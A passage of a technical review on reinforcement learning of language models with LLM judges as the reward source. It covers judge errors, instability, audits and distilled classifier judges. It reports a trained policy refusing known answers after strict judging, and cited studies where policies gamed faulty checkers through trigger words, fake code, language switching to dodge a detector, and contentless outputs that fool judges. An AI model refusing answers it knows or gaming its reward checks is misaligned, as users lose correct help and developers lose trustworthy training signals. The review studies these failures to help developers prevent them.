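Correct verdicts also did little to teach the policy which of its own answers to trust on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which answered every question 32 times and was scored on a vote among its answers. They counted the untrained model as saying "I don't know" on the questions where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained policy said it. They scored both with the training reward, recomputed from the true answers and scaled to run from 0 to 100. On average, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8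 points below the untrained model. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but both gains could be chance. Training had mostly taught the policy to do in one attempt what the untrained model could already do with 32 attempts and a vote.

Yue and Vance also tracked individual answers. After training with Sonnet, 2.0 answers per 100 changed from wrong to right and 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of these changes had nothing to do with Sonnet's knowledge, because a policy trained only on its own majority vote corrected 0.8 answers and spoiled 1.1. The part due to Sonnet is therefore

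$$(2.0 - 1.5) - (0.8 - 1.1) = 0.8$$

answers per 100. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the answer key and 1.2 for the judge with the reference. A knowledgeable grader thus added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. This makes sense, because a reward can only select among answers that the policy already produces, and knowing the father of one king says little about the father of another.

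Other training set-ups can improve recall much more. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with GRPO and raised their accuracy on new facts by about ten points on average over three sets of questions. On one set, Llama rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. They used up to 10,000 training questions, did not reward "I don't know", and gave the penalty for drifting from the original model 1/200 of the weight that Yue and Vance used. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the reference answer, but the policies still did not learn new facts from the judge. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models could usually find the answers that the trained ones gave in one attempt. The figure of one answer per hundred therefore applies to short runs that keep the policy close to the original model. In both studies, the policy mostly drew on knowledge it already had.

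The form of an answer does carry over, because a policy can use it for any question. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to write the long answers that their judges rewarded. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training with the judge OLMo-2-13B made Llama answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and Llama correctly answered about a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

### How Llama stopped naming the capitals of former states

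Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states on a separate test list, including Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with Qwen3.5-9B at the strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187. None of the 270 questions had appeared in training. Llama still answered almost every question about the capitals of 65 present-day countries.

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those correct answers.

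The judge had to reject many right answers because the threshold was so strict. If a share $\rho$ of the policy's answers are right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones, however much it knows. About 83% of Llama's answers were right and the judge accepted 37%, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right answers. In practice, this meant a threshold of about 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, and the program counted this as a rejection.

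The rejected answers were mainly about former states because the judge was somewhat less confident about those. At this threshold, it accepted 86% of Llama's correct answers about present-day capitals on the test list but only 13% of those about former states. Gaps in the judge's knowledge explain little of this. When Yue and Vance asked the judge a set of trivia questions directly, it correctly answered 67% of those on which it had rejected a correct answer from Llama.

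GRPO then turned the rejections into a preference for "I don't know". Suppose a group contains seven answers of "Rome" and one "I don't know". If the judge rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, which gives "I don't know" an advantage of about +2.6 and each "Rome" about −0.4. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs are reversed. A probability of 0.96 instead of 0.99 can therefore determine whether training pushes the policy towards answering or refusing.

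Llama learned a rule based on the kind of question, which was cruder than the judge's own verdicts. It refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals for which this judge would have accepted its answer. With OLMo-2-13B as the judge, Llama refused only 5% of the questions about present-day countries, even though that judge rejected 46% of its right answers to them.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so the knowledge was still in the model.

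The other judges had similar effects. Across four open-weight judges at the strictest threshold, Llama refused to name 89–98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B refused to name 53–82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. When Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but randomly rejected enough right answers to produce the same overall rate of "I don't know", Llama refused to name 50% of these capitals and Qwen2.5-7B 19%.

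The same problem appeared on new questions of a second kind, "In what country is X?". Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

### Changing twelve verdicts

These comparisons don't establish whether the twelve training answers caused the loss. Yue and Vance tested this by copying a judge's rejections into a fixed list, editing only the verdicts on those twelve answers, and training without a judge.

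With a strict list copied from the judge Mistral-Nemo-12B, the share of former-state capitals that the policies refused depended on how many of the twelve answers the list rejected:

| Rejected out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen2.5-7B refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs. Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the capitals.

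Yue and Vance repeated the test with a more lenient list, copied from Qwen3.5-9B at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Across three runs of each kind, the lowest refusal rate with the rejections was 79%, and the highest without them was 13%. Since the twelve verdicts were the only deliberate change, this is strong evidence that they caused the increase in refusals.

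### Why errors with a pattern add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied training on mathematics problems and found a mechanism that probably applies here too. GRPO adds up the changes suggested by all the prompts in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. A wrong reward adds an error to that total. For $B$ errors $e_1, \dots, e_B$ with typical size $s$, the total error satisfies

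$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} e_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

where $\bar\rho$ measures how far the errors point in the same direction. If 256 errors are unrelated, $\bar\rho$ is zero and their total is only 16 times as large as one error. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.04, the total is about 54 times as large.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing 20% of the correct rewards. Reversing them at random did not change the expected direction of the update. When they instead followed a shared rule, reversing the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update had a cosine of only 0.29 with the correct one (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Rejecting right answers about former states is also a shared rule, although they tested length, not subject matter. They expect even unrelated errors to build up when training returns to the same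 prompts, which fits the finding that policies memorised wrong answers through repetition.

### Why accuracy and refusal rates miss the loss

The table shows Yue and Vance's measurements for Llama on PopQA. The score is the recomputed reward on new questions, and the last column covers the former-state capitals that Llama knew before training.

| Grader | Score | Share of "I don't know" | Former-state capitals refused |
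|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 85.9 | 11% | 0% |
| Llama's own majority vote | 82.9 | 20% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as many accepted as by the key | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 50% accepted | 74.3 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 35% accepted | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

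A developer might well choose the setting in the third-last row, where the policy scores slightly above the untrained model and gives a third as many wrong answers as with the lenient threshold. But this policy has also lost 42% of the former-state capitals on average, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. With two of the other judges, the policy lost only 3% and 7% at the same level of strictness, so the loss depends on the judge as well as the threshold.

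The loss barely changes the average score because each kind of question is a small part of the test. Only 11 of the 750 PopQA test questions are about former-state capitals that Llama knew. If it refuses all 11, it loses half a point of reward on each, which lowers the score by 0.7 on the 100-point scale.

The total number of refusals is not a useful measure of the judge's influence either. Across all three question sets, policies trained with strict judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges only changed which questions the policies refused.

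### Why a vote of five judges did not help

Yue and Vance also trained policies with a majority vote of all five open-weight judges, set to accept 35% of answers. Llama refused 95% of the former-state capitals and Qwen2.5-7B refused 85%. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also did in 76–88% of cases. The panel therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve important training answers.

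Shared errors also limited the panels of judges described earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove these errors.

A panel might still help if a developer used it to avoid a strict threshold. Yue and Vance's panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it had been set to accept only as many wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% setting, it would have rejected two of the twelve answers from one policy and four from the other, compared with four to eight for single judges. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the panel at this looser setting.

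### What a stronger judge adds

The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are encouraging for developers who use a strong closed-source judge. In six runs, the policies trained with it as judge never refused to name a former-state capital they had known. Averaged over both policies and all three question sets, they scored 2.0 points higher than policies trained on their own majority vote. Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer gave a larger advantage of 3.1 points.

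Sonnet's judgments also helped determine which answers counted as right in the test, which may have favored the policies trained with Sonnet as judge. Human annotators agreed with these judgments on 93% of the items they checked. When Yue and Vance scored answers against the answer key alone, Sonnet's contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.5 corrected answers per hundred.

Sonnet may have avoided the problem because it never needed a strict threshold. It rated each answer on five levels, and the program accepted the top two. In a related test, the judge's knowledge alone did not prevent the problem. When Yue and Vance made the judge with the reference accept only 35% of answers, the Llama policies trained with it refused to answer 73% of the questions about former-state capitals. They did not test Sonnet with the same restriction.

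### Rewarding agreement instead of using a judge

If little of a judge's knowledge carries over to the trained model's answers to new questions, a developer may be able to train without a judge. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* and *TTRL* (2025) both study a reward based on the policy's own answers. The policy answers each question several times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

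Yue and Vance adapted this reward for a policy that can answer "I don't know". Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The sampling took 24,000 short answers in total, whereas a judge needs up to 30,720 calls in every run.

Averaged over both policies and all three question sets, policies trained this way scored only 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key (95% interval: 1.1 below to 0.7 above). They also kept most of the former-state capitals. Llama refused 11% of them and Qwen2.5-7B refused 9%.

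The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. If each sampled answer is right with probability $q$, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples picks the less likely answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(q - 1/2)^2}$$

With 33 samples, the vote is wrong at most 7% of the time if $q = 0.7$ and at least 93% of the time if $q = 0.3$. In the second case, taking more samples makes a wrong vote even more likely. The answers alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

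Qwen2.5-7B had this problem on TriviaQA. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, but the vote still rewarded it. The policy learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers removed the gap. A developer needs labelled questions to find the right number, and 100 may not be enough. In repeated draws of 100 labelled questions, the estimated number of matching answers at which this model was right half the time ranged from 15 to 31.

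The vote can also go wrong if the program keeps updating it during training, because the policy can then earn more reward by making its answers agree than by making them right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained this way on difficult mathematics problems improved at first but later gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. Votes taken once from the untrained model kept training stable and worked about as well. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the update that an answer key would give. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics.

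Like making the judge answer first, voting works only for answers that a program can compare.

### Auditing rejections by kind of question

A developer who uses a judge can check for this problem before training. Yue and Vance recommend collecting the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, having the judge score them, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop giving them. The developer could also use a sample of answers that people have checked. The audit needs only the judge's verdicts, so it works with any closed-source judge, and judging 750 answers once each costs about a fortieth as much as the judging in the small run.

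In the experiments, policies refused at most 12% of the former-state capitals when the judge had rejected two or fewer of the twelve training answers, and between 28% and 98% when it had rejected seven or more.

An audit has to sort questions into narrow kinds. Strict judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident right answers about capitals, the lowest share of any kind that Yue and Vance counted, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. An audit that grouped all capitals together would have missed the problem with former states. The counts also predicted losses less well when the judge's threshold was lenient. The rank correlation between rejections before training and refusals afterwards was 0.65 at the strictest threshold, but only 0.14 when the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key.

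The developer should therefore also count each kind of refusal after training, ideally on questions that the untrained model answered correctly. Blocking the response "I don't know", as Yue and Vance did, shows whether the policy can still give the correct answers. Liu and colleagues likewise advise auditing policies trained with several judges, since combining judges does not remove the biases they share.

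### How far the findings reach

The judges that caused these losses were all open-weight models about the same size as the policies. Sonnet, the only closed-source judge, caused none. The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave short answers from memory, and could earn half the reward by refusing. In further runs with smaller policies, judges' doubts about kinds of question also carried over to the policies, but more weakly.

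It is unclear whether the same thing happens with essays, advice or software agents. Yue and Vance tried to set up a test with open-ended requests but did not train a policy, because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on any category. A policy that could not answer "I don't know" would also have to react in some other way, perhaps by giving an answer the judge prefers.

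A closed-source judge could still produce such a pattern if its training data is older than the facts in the reference answers. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted its prior knowledge. If a developer used such a judge to train a policy on recent events, the wrong rejections would fall mostly on one recognisable kind of question. Yue and Vance did not test this case, and an audit based only on the untrained policy's answers could miss it, because that policy would lack the new facts too. The developer would also need to have the judge score some correct answers about recent events.

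## How judging errors make training unstable

Two judges with the same error rate can affect a training run very differently, depending on which rollouts they misjudge. Random noise, such as a verdict that changes when the judge scores the same answer again, largely cancels out over many prompts. Systematic error, where the judge misjudges every answer of a certain kind, adds up, as Wilson and colleagues found. A judge that gives all rollouts the same score provides no training signal. And if the judge's standard shifts during the run, later updates can undo earlier ones.

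### What one wrong verdict does in a group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a prompt, two of them are correct, and the judge gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Suppose the judge rejects one of the two right answers because it mentions a fact that contradicts the judge's prior knowledge. That answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, and the other right answer gets +2.65. The policy still learns to prefer a right answer, but it also learns to avoid mentioning that fact.

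If all eight answers in a group are correct and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge rejects one by chance, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the most extreme value possible in a group of eight.

| The eight rollouts | Judge's verdicts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | Accepts both right answers | +1.73 | −0.58 |
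| Two right | Accepts only one right answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All right | Rejects one | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| All wrong | Accepts one | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Any mixture | Same verdict for all | 0 | 0 |

Rare errors have such large effects because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In any group where the rewards differ at all, the squared advantages add up to the size of the group:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = G$$

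By this measure, a group whose scores differ only because of one mistaken verdict counts as much as a group where half the answers are right. The size of the difference does not matter either. If a judge rates seven answers 8 out of 10 and one answer 7, the lower-rated answer gets −2.65, the same as if the judge had accepted the other seven and rejected it.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) warns that this can destabilise training. It keeps mainly the roughly 10% of prompts whose rollouts differ most, because the model collapsed when trained on unfiltered data. The filter measures differences in a model's own certainty rather than in a judge's scores, but the division magnifies small differences in either. A developer can also leave out the division, as Mao and colleagues did. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the answer rated 7 then gets an advantage of only about −0.09.

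Judging errors make training more unstable as the policy improves, because more groups consist entirely of right answers. If a judge randomly rejects 5% of right answers, it will reject at least one answer in about 34% of those groups, assuming eight answers per group. The resulting updates roughly cancel over time, but they add noise when fewer groups provide a useful training signal.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

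When the judge's errors are random, right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, as long as the judge accepts a larger share of right answers ($t$) than of wrong ones ($f$). Zhou tracked the difference, $t - f$. A smaller positive difference weakens the useful part of the update but does not reverse it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random reward errors with systematic ones. They used a variant of GRPO to train two open-weight models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Code can check these answers, so the researchers could deliberately add errors to the rewards and still measure true accuracy. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

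| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
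| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the policy soon learned to produce them. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rollouts earned the same reward and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned different habits along with them. A policy that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, while one rewarded for "python" began writing fake code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues predict which habits do damage by averaging the advantages that outputs containing a trigger would have with correct rewards. When a common trigger had a negative average, meaning that outputs containing it were worse than the others, training tended to collapse. Common triggers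 with a positive average tended to make accuracy level off. Rare triggers with a negative average usually disappeared before doing any harm.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how good the trained policies would be. In one test, the researchers had it accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who compares judges only by their accuracy on a fixed set of answers could therefore choose the more harmful one.

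A real judge's errors are less regular than planted ones, but they can be just as persistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a wrong program that slips past programming tests will pass every time the policy writes it, so the error never averages out. If a judge's prior knowledge includes a false claim, the judge can likewise reward that claim throughout a run. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that collapsed when the policy learned to produce outputs with no content, which its open-weight judge rewarded. The paper also found this weakness in closed-source judges, mostly to a lesser degree.

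Occasional correct rewards can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on one step in ten, in most cases accuracy no longer levelled off early. Preventing the collapse required the correct checker on every second step. The policy usually kept the bad habit but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything and had no further influence, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct checker. A developer with a limited supply of trusted answers might get a similar benefit by using them for whole steps at regular intervals, at least against the milder faults.

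### False negatives and the speed of learning

The planted false negatives delayed learning but did not prevent it, because the policies found ways to avoid them. When the checker rejected right answers in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If the judge rejects every answer on some subject, the policy cannot avoid the errors this way. It learns nothing useful about that subject or, if it can earn a reward by saying "I don't know", it may stop answering such questions, as Llama did with former capitals.

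False negatives do the most harm on hard prompts, where few rollouts are correct. If a judge rejects each correct rollout independently with probability $n$, it rejects all $k$ correct rollouts in a group with probability $n^k$. With $n = 0.3$, that happens in 30% of groups with one correct rollout, 9% of groups with two and fewer than 1% of groups with four. However, if the judge rejects an answer because it conflicts with the judge's prior knowledge, it will probably reject every rollout that gives that answer, so having more correct rollouts in the group helps little.

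*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss for a rule-based mathematics checker. Two language models regraded 226,000 answers that the checker had marked wrong. In 38.5% of cases, both models marked the answer correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these cases by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. Most of the checker's errors involved ordinary words in an answer, formatting or notation.

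Early in GRPO training on difficult problems, with eight rollouts per problem, the checker marked all eight answers wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. About 15% of the problems therefore gave the policy no training signal even though it had solved them at least once. The gap narrowed later in training.

To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every answer the checker rejected. This added 6% to the cost of training, and the policies learned faster. One 7-billion-parameter policy scored 68.7% with the second model and 58.6% without it on problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, but its average score on three ordinary mathematics tests hardly changed. The researchers had also picked training problems on which the checker was known to make mistakes, so most developers should expect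 a smaller benefit.

Language-model judges handle variations in wording and notation better, but they also produce false negatives. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference when the reference conflicted with its prior knowledge. Developers should be careful about making a judge more lenient to reduce false negatives. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a small judge accepted most of the correct programs but also many wrong ones, and its rewards were less useful for training than a larger judge's. Each judge was used in only one run, so the result doesn't show which kind of error does more harm.

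### Scores that do not tell rollouts apart

A run can also stop learning without any verdict being wrong. *AgriManager* (2026) trains models to manage farms and discards any prompt whose four rollouts all earn the same reward. In some settings, the policy settled into taking no action. Every rollout then earned the same reward, the program discarded all 16 prompts in each batch, and training stopped. Most of these runs ended within 35 steps. The rewards apparently didn't come from a language model, but a judge that gives every rollout the same score would have the same effect.

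In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges fail to distinguish between rollouts. They trained two small open-weight policies on medical and scientific questions, with eight rollouts per question. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, were also open-weight. They checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it met.

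The researchers measured the share of answer pairs within a group that had equal rewards, and the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal. In their example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are ties, but the group still affects the policy. The advantages are about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but learns very little about which of the others is best.

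With true-or-false verdicts, between 26% and 69% of pairs tied, depending on the policy, the judge, the subject and the instructions. Between 2.6% and 39% of groups were uniform. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Checking all the criteria in one call is cheaper but usually increased ties. In the worst case, ties rose from 26% to 64% and uniform groups from 3% to 34%.

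Policies trained on ratings also did slightly better, scoring higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as judge. The average gain in those 8 was about one point out of 100. A stronger open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded these tests.

More accurate judgements did not reliably produce better training. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models, including GPT-4.1. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they usually trained better policies. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that is off by one point counts as 90% right while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as zero. This difference should have favoured ratings, so their lower accuracy is still surprising. Ratings probably trained better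 policies because GRPO benefits from fine distinctions between answers, even when individual scores are slightly off.

Tie rates also don't reliably predict how well the trained policy will perform. When GPT-OSS-20B gave medical verdicts without an explanation, one policy's ties rose from 35% to 69%, and uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, rose from 6% to 39%. The trained policy still scored about the same on both medical tests. The remaining groups evidently provided enough training signal, although the developer paid for verdicts on the uniform groups too.

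Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove what happens when a judge with constant scores supplies only part of the reward. In their experiments, the policy writes a plan, a second model with fixed weights follows the plan to write a program, and tests check the program. Half of the reward comes from the tests. The other half is the judge's score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the program's chance of passing. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score $c$, the expected reward for plan $i$ is

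$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of passing with the plan and $q_0$ the chance without one. Both $c$ and $q_0$ are the same for the whole group, so the plans rank exactly as they would by their chance of passing. The judge adds nothing to the ranking.

The open-weight judge Qwen2.5-7B gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans, so its scores barely distinguished one plan from another. Policies trained with it passed 51.5% of the programming tests, compared with 52.3% for policies trained without a judge. Policies trained with a reward model that had been trained to score plans passed 54.9%, so scoring plan quality was useful, but this judge could not do it.

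A judge like this would do more harm if it supplied the whole reward. If it gave the top score to 95.5% of rollouts at random, all the scores would be identical in 69% of groups of eight, and those groups would provide no learning signal. In another 26%, exactly one rollout would miss the top score and receive an advantage of −2.65.

### Measuring the judge's noise before training

More varied scores help only if the variation reflects real differences between the answers, since even a judge that scored at random would almost never produce a tie. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a test of whether the variation is meaningful, which they used at the information company Thomson Reuters while training a model for legal and other professional work.

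They take a fixed set of prompts with several rollouts each and have the judge score every rollout several times under identical settings. Differences between repeated scores of one rollout can only be noise, and their average variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. The variance between rollouts for the same prompt, using one score for each as in training, is $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$. This contains both real differences and noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

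$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

If scores within a group have a variance of 0.05 and repeated scores of the same rollout have a variance of 0.04, noise accounts for 80% of the variation. The remaining differences between rollouts have half the standard deviation of the noise. Scoring each rollout four times and averaging would cut the noise variance to 0.01. Noise would then account for half of the variation, but the judge would cost four times as much.

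Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They used it to rule out judges, prompts and settings whose scores were mostly noise. They also used it in designing their rubrics, replacing single overall scores with four to six separate criteria because a judge that has to weigh several qualities at once may weigh them differently each time.

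A judge can have a high ratio and still be wrong. One that always scores longer answers higher, or always rejects a fact that conflicts with its prior knowledge, is consistent and would pass the test, so the researchers also compared their judges' scores with human experts' opinions. The judges appear to have been open-weight, but the test uses only scores, so it works with closed-source judges too. Scoring eight rollouts for each of 50 prompts five times takes 2,000 verdicts, about a fifteenth of the 30,720 in the small run.

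### When the judge changes during a run

The provider of a closed-source judge controls its weights and software, whereas a developer who hosts an open-weight judge can keep both fixed for the whole run. Some variation in verdicts is random. This randomness flipped 6–9% of verdicts in Sun and colleagues' tests, and a developer cannot always switch it off.

The provider might also answer requests with more than one version of a model. Chen and colleagues could not rule this out when they compared their model with closed-source ones, because customers can reach those only through the provider's interface. They do not report that it happened. During training, it could cause identical answers to earn different rewards. For example, if all eight rollouts give the same answer and half of the requests go to a version that rejects it, four rollouts get an advantage of +1 and four get −1. The policy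 then learns from differences unrelated to the answer.

The damage from a complete change of version depends on what changes. If the new version scores every answer 0.1 higher, GRPO subtracts the difference and the policy is unaffected. If the new version accepts different answers as correct, the advantages can change sign. Suppose two of the eight rollouts give one answer and six give another. If the old version accepts only the first answer, the two rollouts get advantages of +1.73 and the six get −0.58. If the new version accepts only the second, these become −1.73 and +0.58, so training begins to undo what the policy learned before.

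Successive models from one provider can differ this much in how they grade, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the swapped-reference study. A developer would know about that switch because the models have different names. Changes a provider makes without renaming the model are harder to detect, because customers see only the replies.

Egashira and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a mid-run change of judge, alternating between a faulty checker and a correct one. The policies often learned to satisfy both, but both checkers were used throughout training. If the judge changes only once, halfway through, training no longer rewards the policy for satisfying the old one. A direct test would switch from one dated version of a closed-source judge to another midway through a run and compare the result with runs that used only one version.

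A developer can specify a dated version of the judge and check that the provider will not retire it before the run ends. To detect unannounced changes, the developer can save 200 rollouts at the start and have the judge score them again at intervals. Ordinary randomness should change about 12 to 18 verdicts. If 30 or more differ, the judge has probably changed. The saved rollouts should include answers about recent events and other subjects on which a new version's knowledge is likely to differ. Tracking the average reward is not enough, because it can stay the same while the judge's verdicts on individual answers change.

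## Training a small classifier to give the reward

A developer can also buy a large judge's verdicts once, train a small model on them, and use the small model to give the reward. The developer holds the small model's weights, so the model stays the same throughout a run, and no provider charges for its verdicts or limits how many it can give. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this at Amazon because calling a large judge throughout training would have cost too much and taken too long. They call their method VERITAS.

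### Choosing one question

VERITAS trains search agents, which write out their reasoning, send a query to a search engine, read the results and reason again. Zhou and colleagues wanted to reward reasoning that follows the evidence, but this is too vague for a small model to judge, so they split it into three criteria: each query should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should use the retrieved text, and the last piece of reasoning should support the final answer. The agents' queries already met the first criterion, so they needed no reward. Ordinary code could check whether the answer appeared in the reasoning, which left only the use of retrieved text for a trained model to judge.

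A small model is better suited to checking an agent's claims against the text it retrieved than to judging whether an answer is true. In one rollout, an agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a page about a banker born to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, but the agent wrote that there was no information about her husband. A judge can spot this mistake from the retrieved text alone, without knowing anything about the Sachs family.

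### Collecting rollouts

The training examples should resemble what the policy will write. Zhou and colleagues took 27,000 examples from Search-R1, the search agent whose training method they planned to modify. Their classifier agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of Search-R1's reasoning about NQ questions and 85% of its reasoning about HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

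The classifier's agreement with Claude on NQ fell to 73% for a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. That version often sent its next query without discussing what it had just retrieved. The classifier passed 34% of that version's reasoning, while Claude passed 24%. Across six agents and two question sets, agreement ranged from 73% to 97%, so a single accuracy figure for a classifier is a poor guide to how well it will judge a policy that behaves differently.

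Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, instead collected examples from a whole training run. They trained a policy with the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B as judge and saved every answer and verdict. Four answers to each of 40,000 questions gave 160,000 examples, including clumsy answers from early in training and better ones from later. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these verdicts. It takes the question, a reference answer and the last step of the policy's solution, and outputs yes or no.

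### Labelling them

People give the most trustworthy labels, but they are slow, so most developers use a strong judge for the bulk of the labels and people for a small check. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label all 27,000 examples and kept 3,000 of them for testing. Anthropic deprecated that model during the project, but the researchers kept using its labels because relabelling everything with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been expensive and the two models agreed on 91.5% of the test examples.

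A classifier trained on a single judge's labels also learns that judge's biases. Sun and colleagues found that most judges of computer-use agents accept too many failed runs, and they trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd, on labels from several strong judges. They gathered about 322,000 verdicts and kept a run only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest disagreed. About 85% of the runs passed this filter. The filter removes many doubtful labels, but it cannot remove errors that all the judges share. It also discards many of the ambiguous runs, which are the most useful for training a reward model.

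A developer can sometimes get labels from how the examples were made. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues needed questions that a set of documents does not answer, so they started from questions with known supporting passages and picked those for which a supporting passage was missing from their document collection. For these questions, a response that says the documents contain no answer counts as better than one that answers anyway. They still needed a language model to decide which responses said this.

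### Training the model

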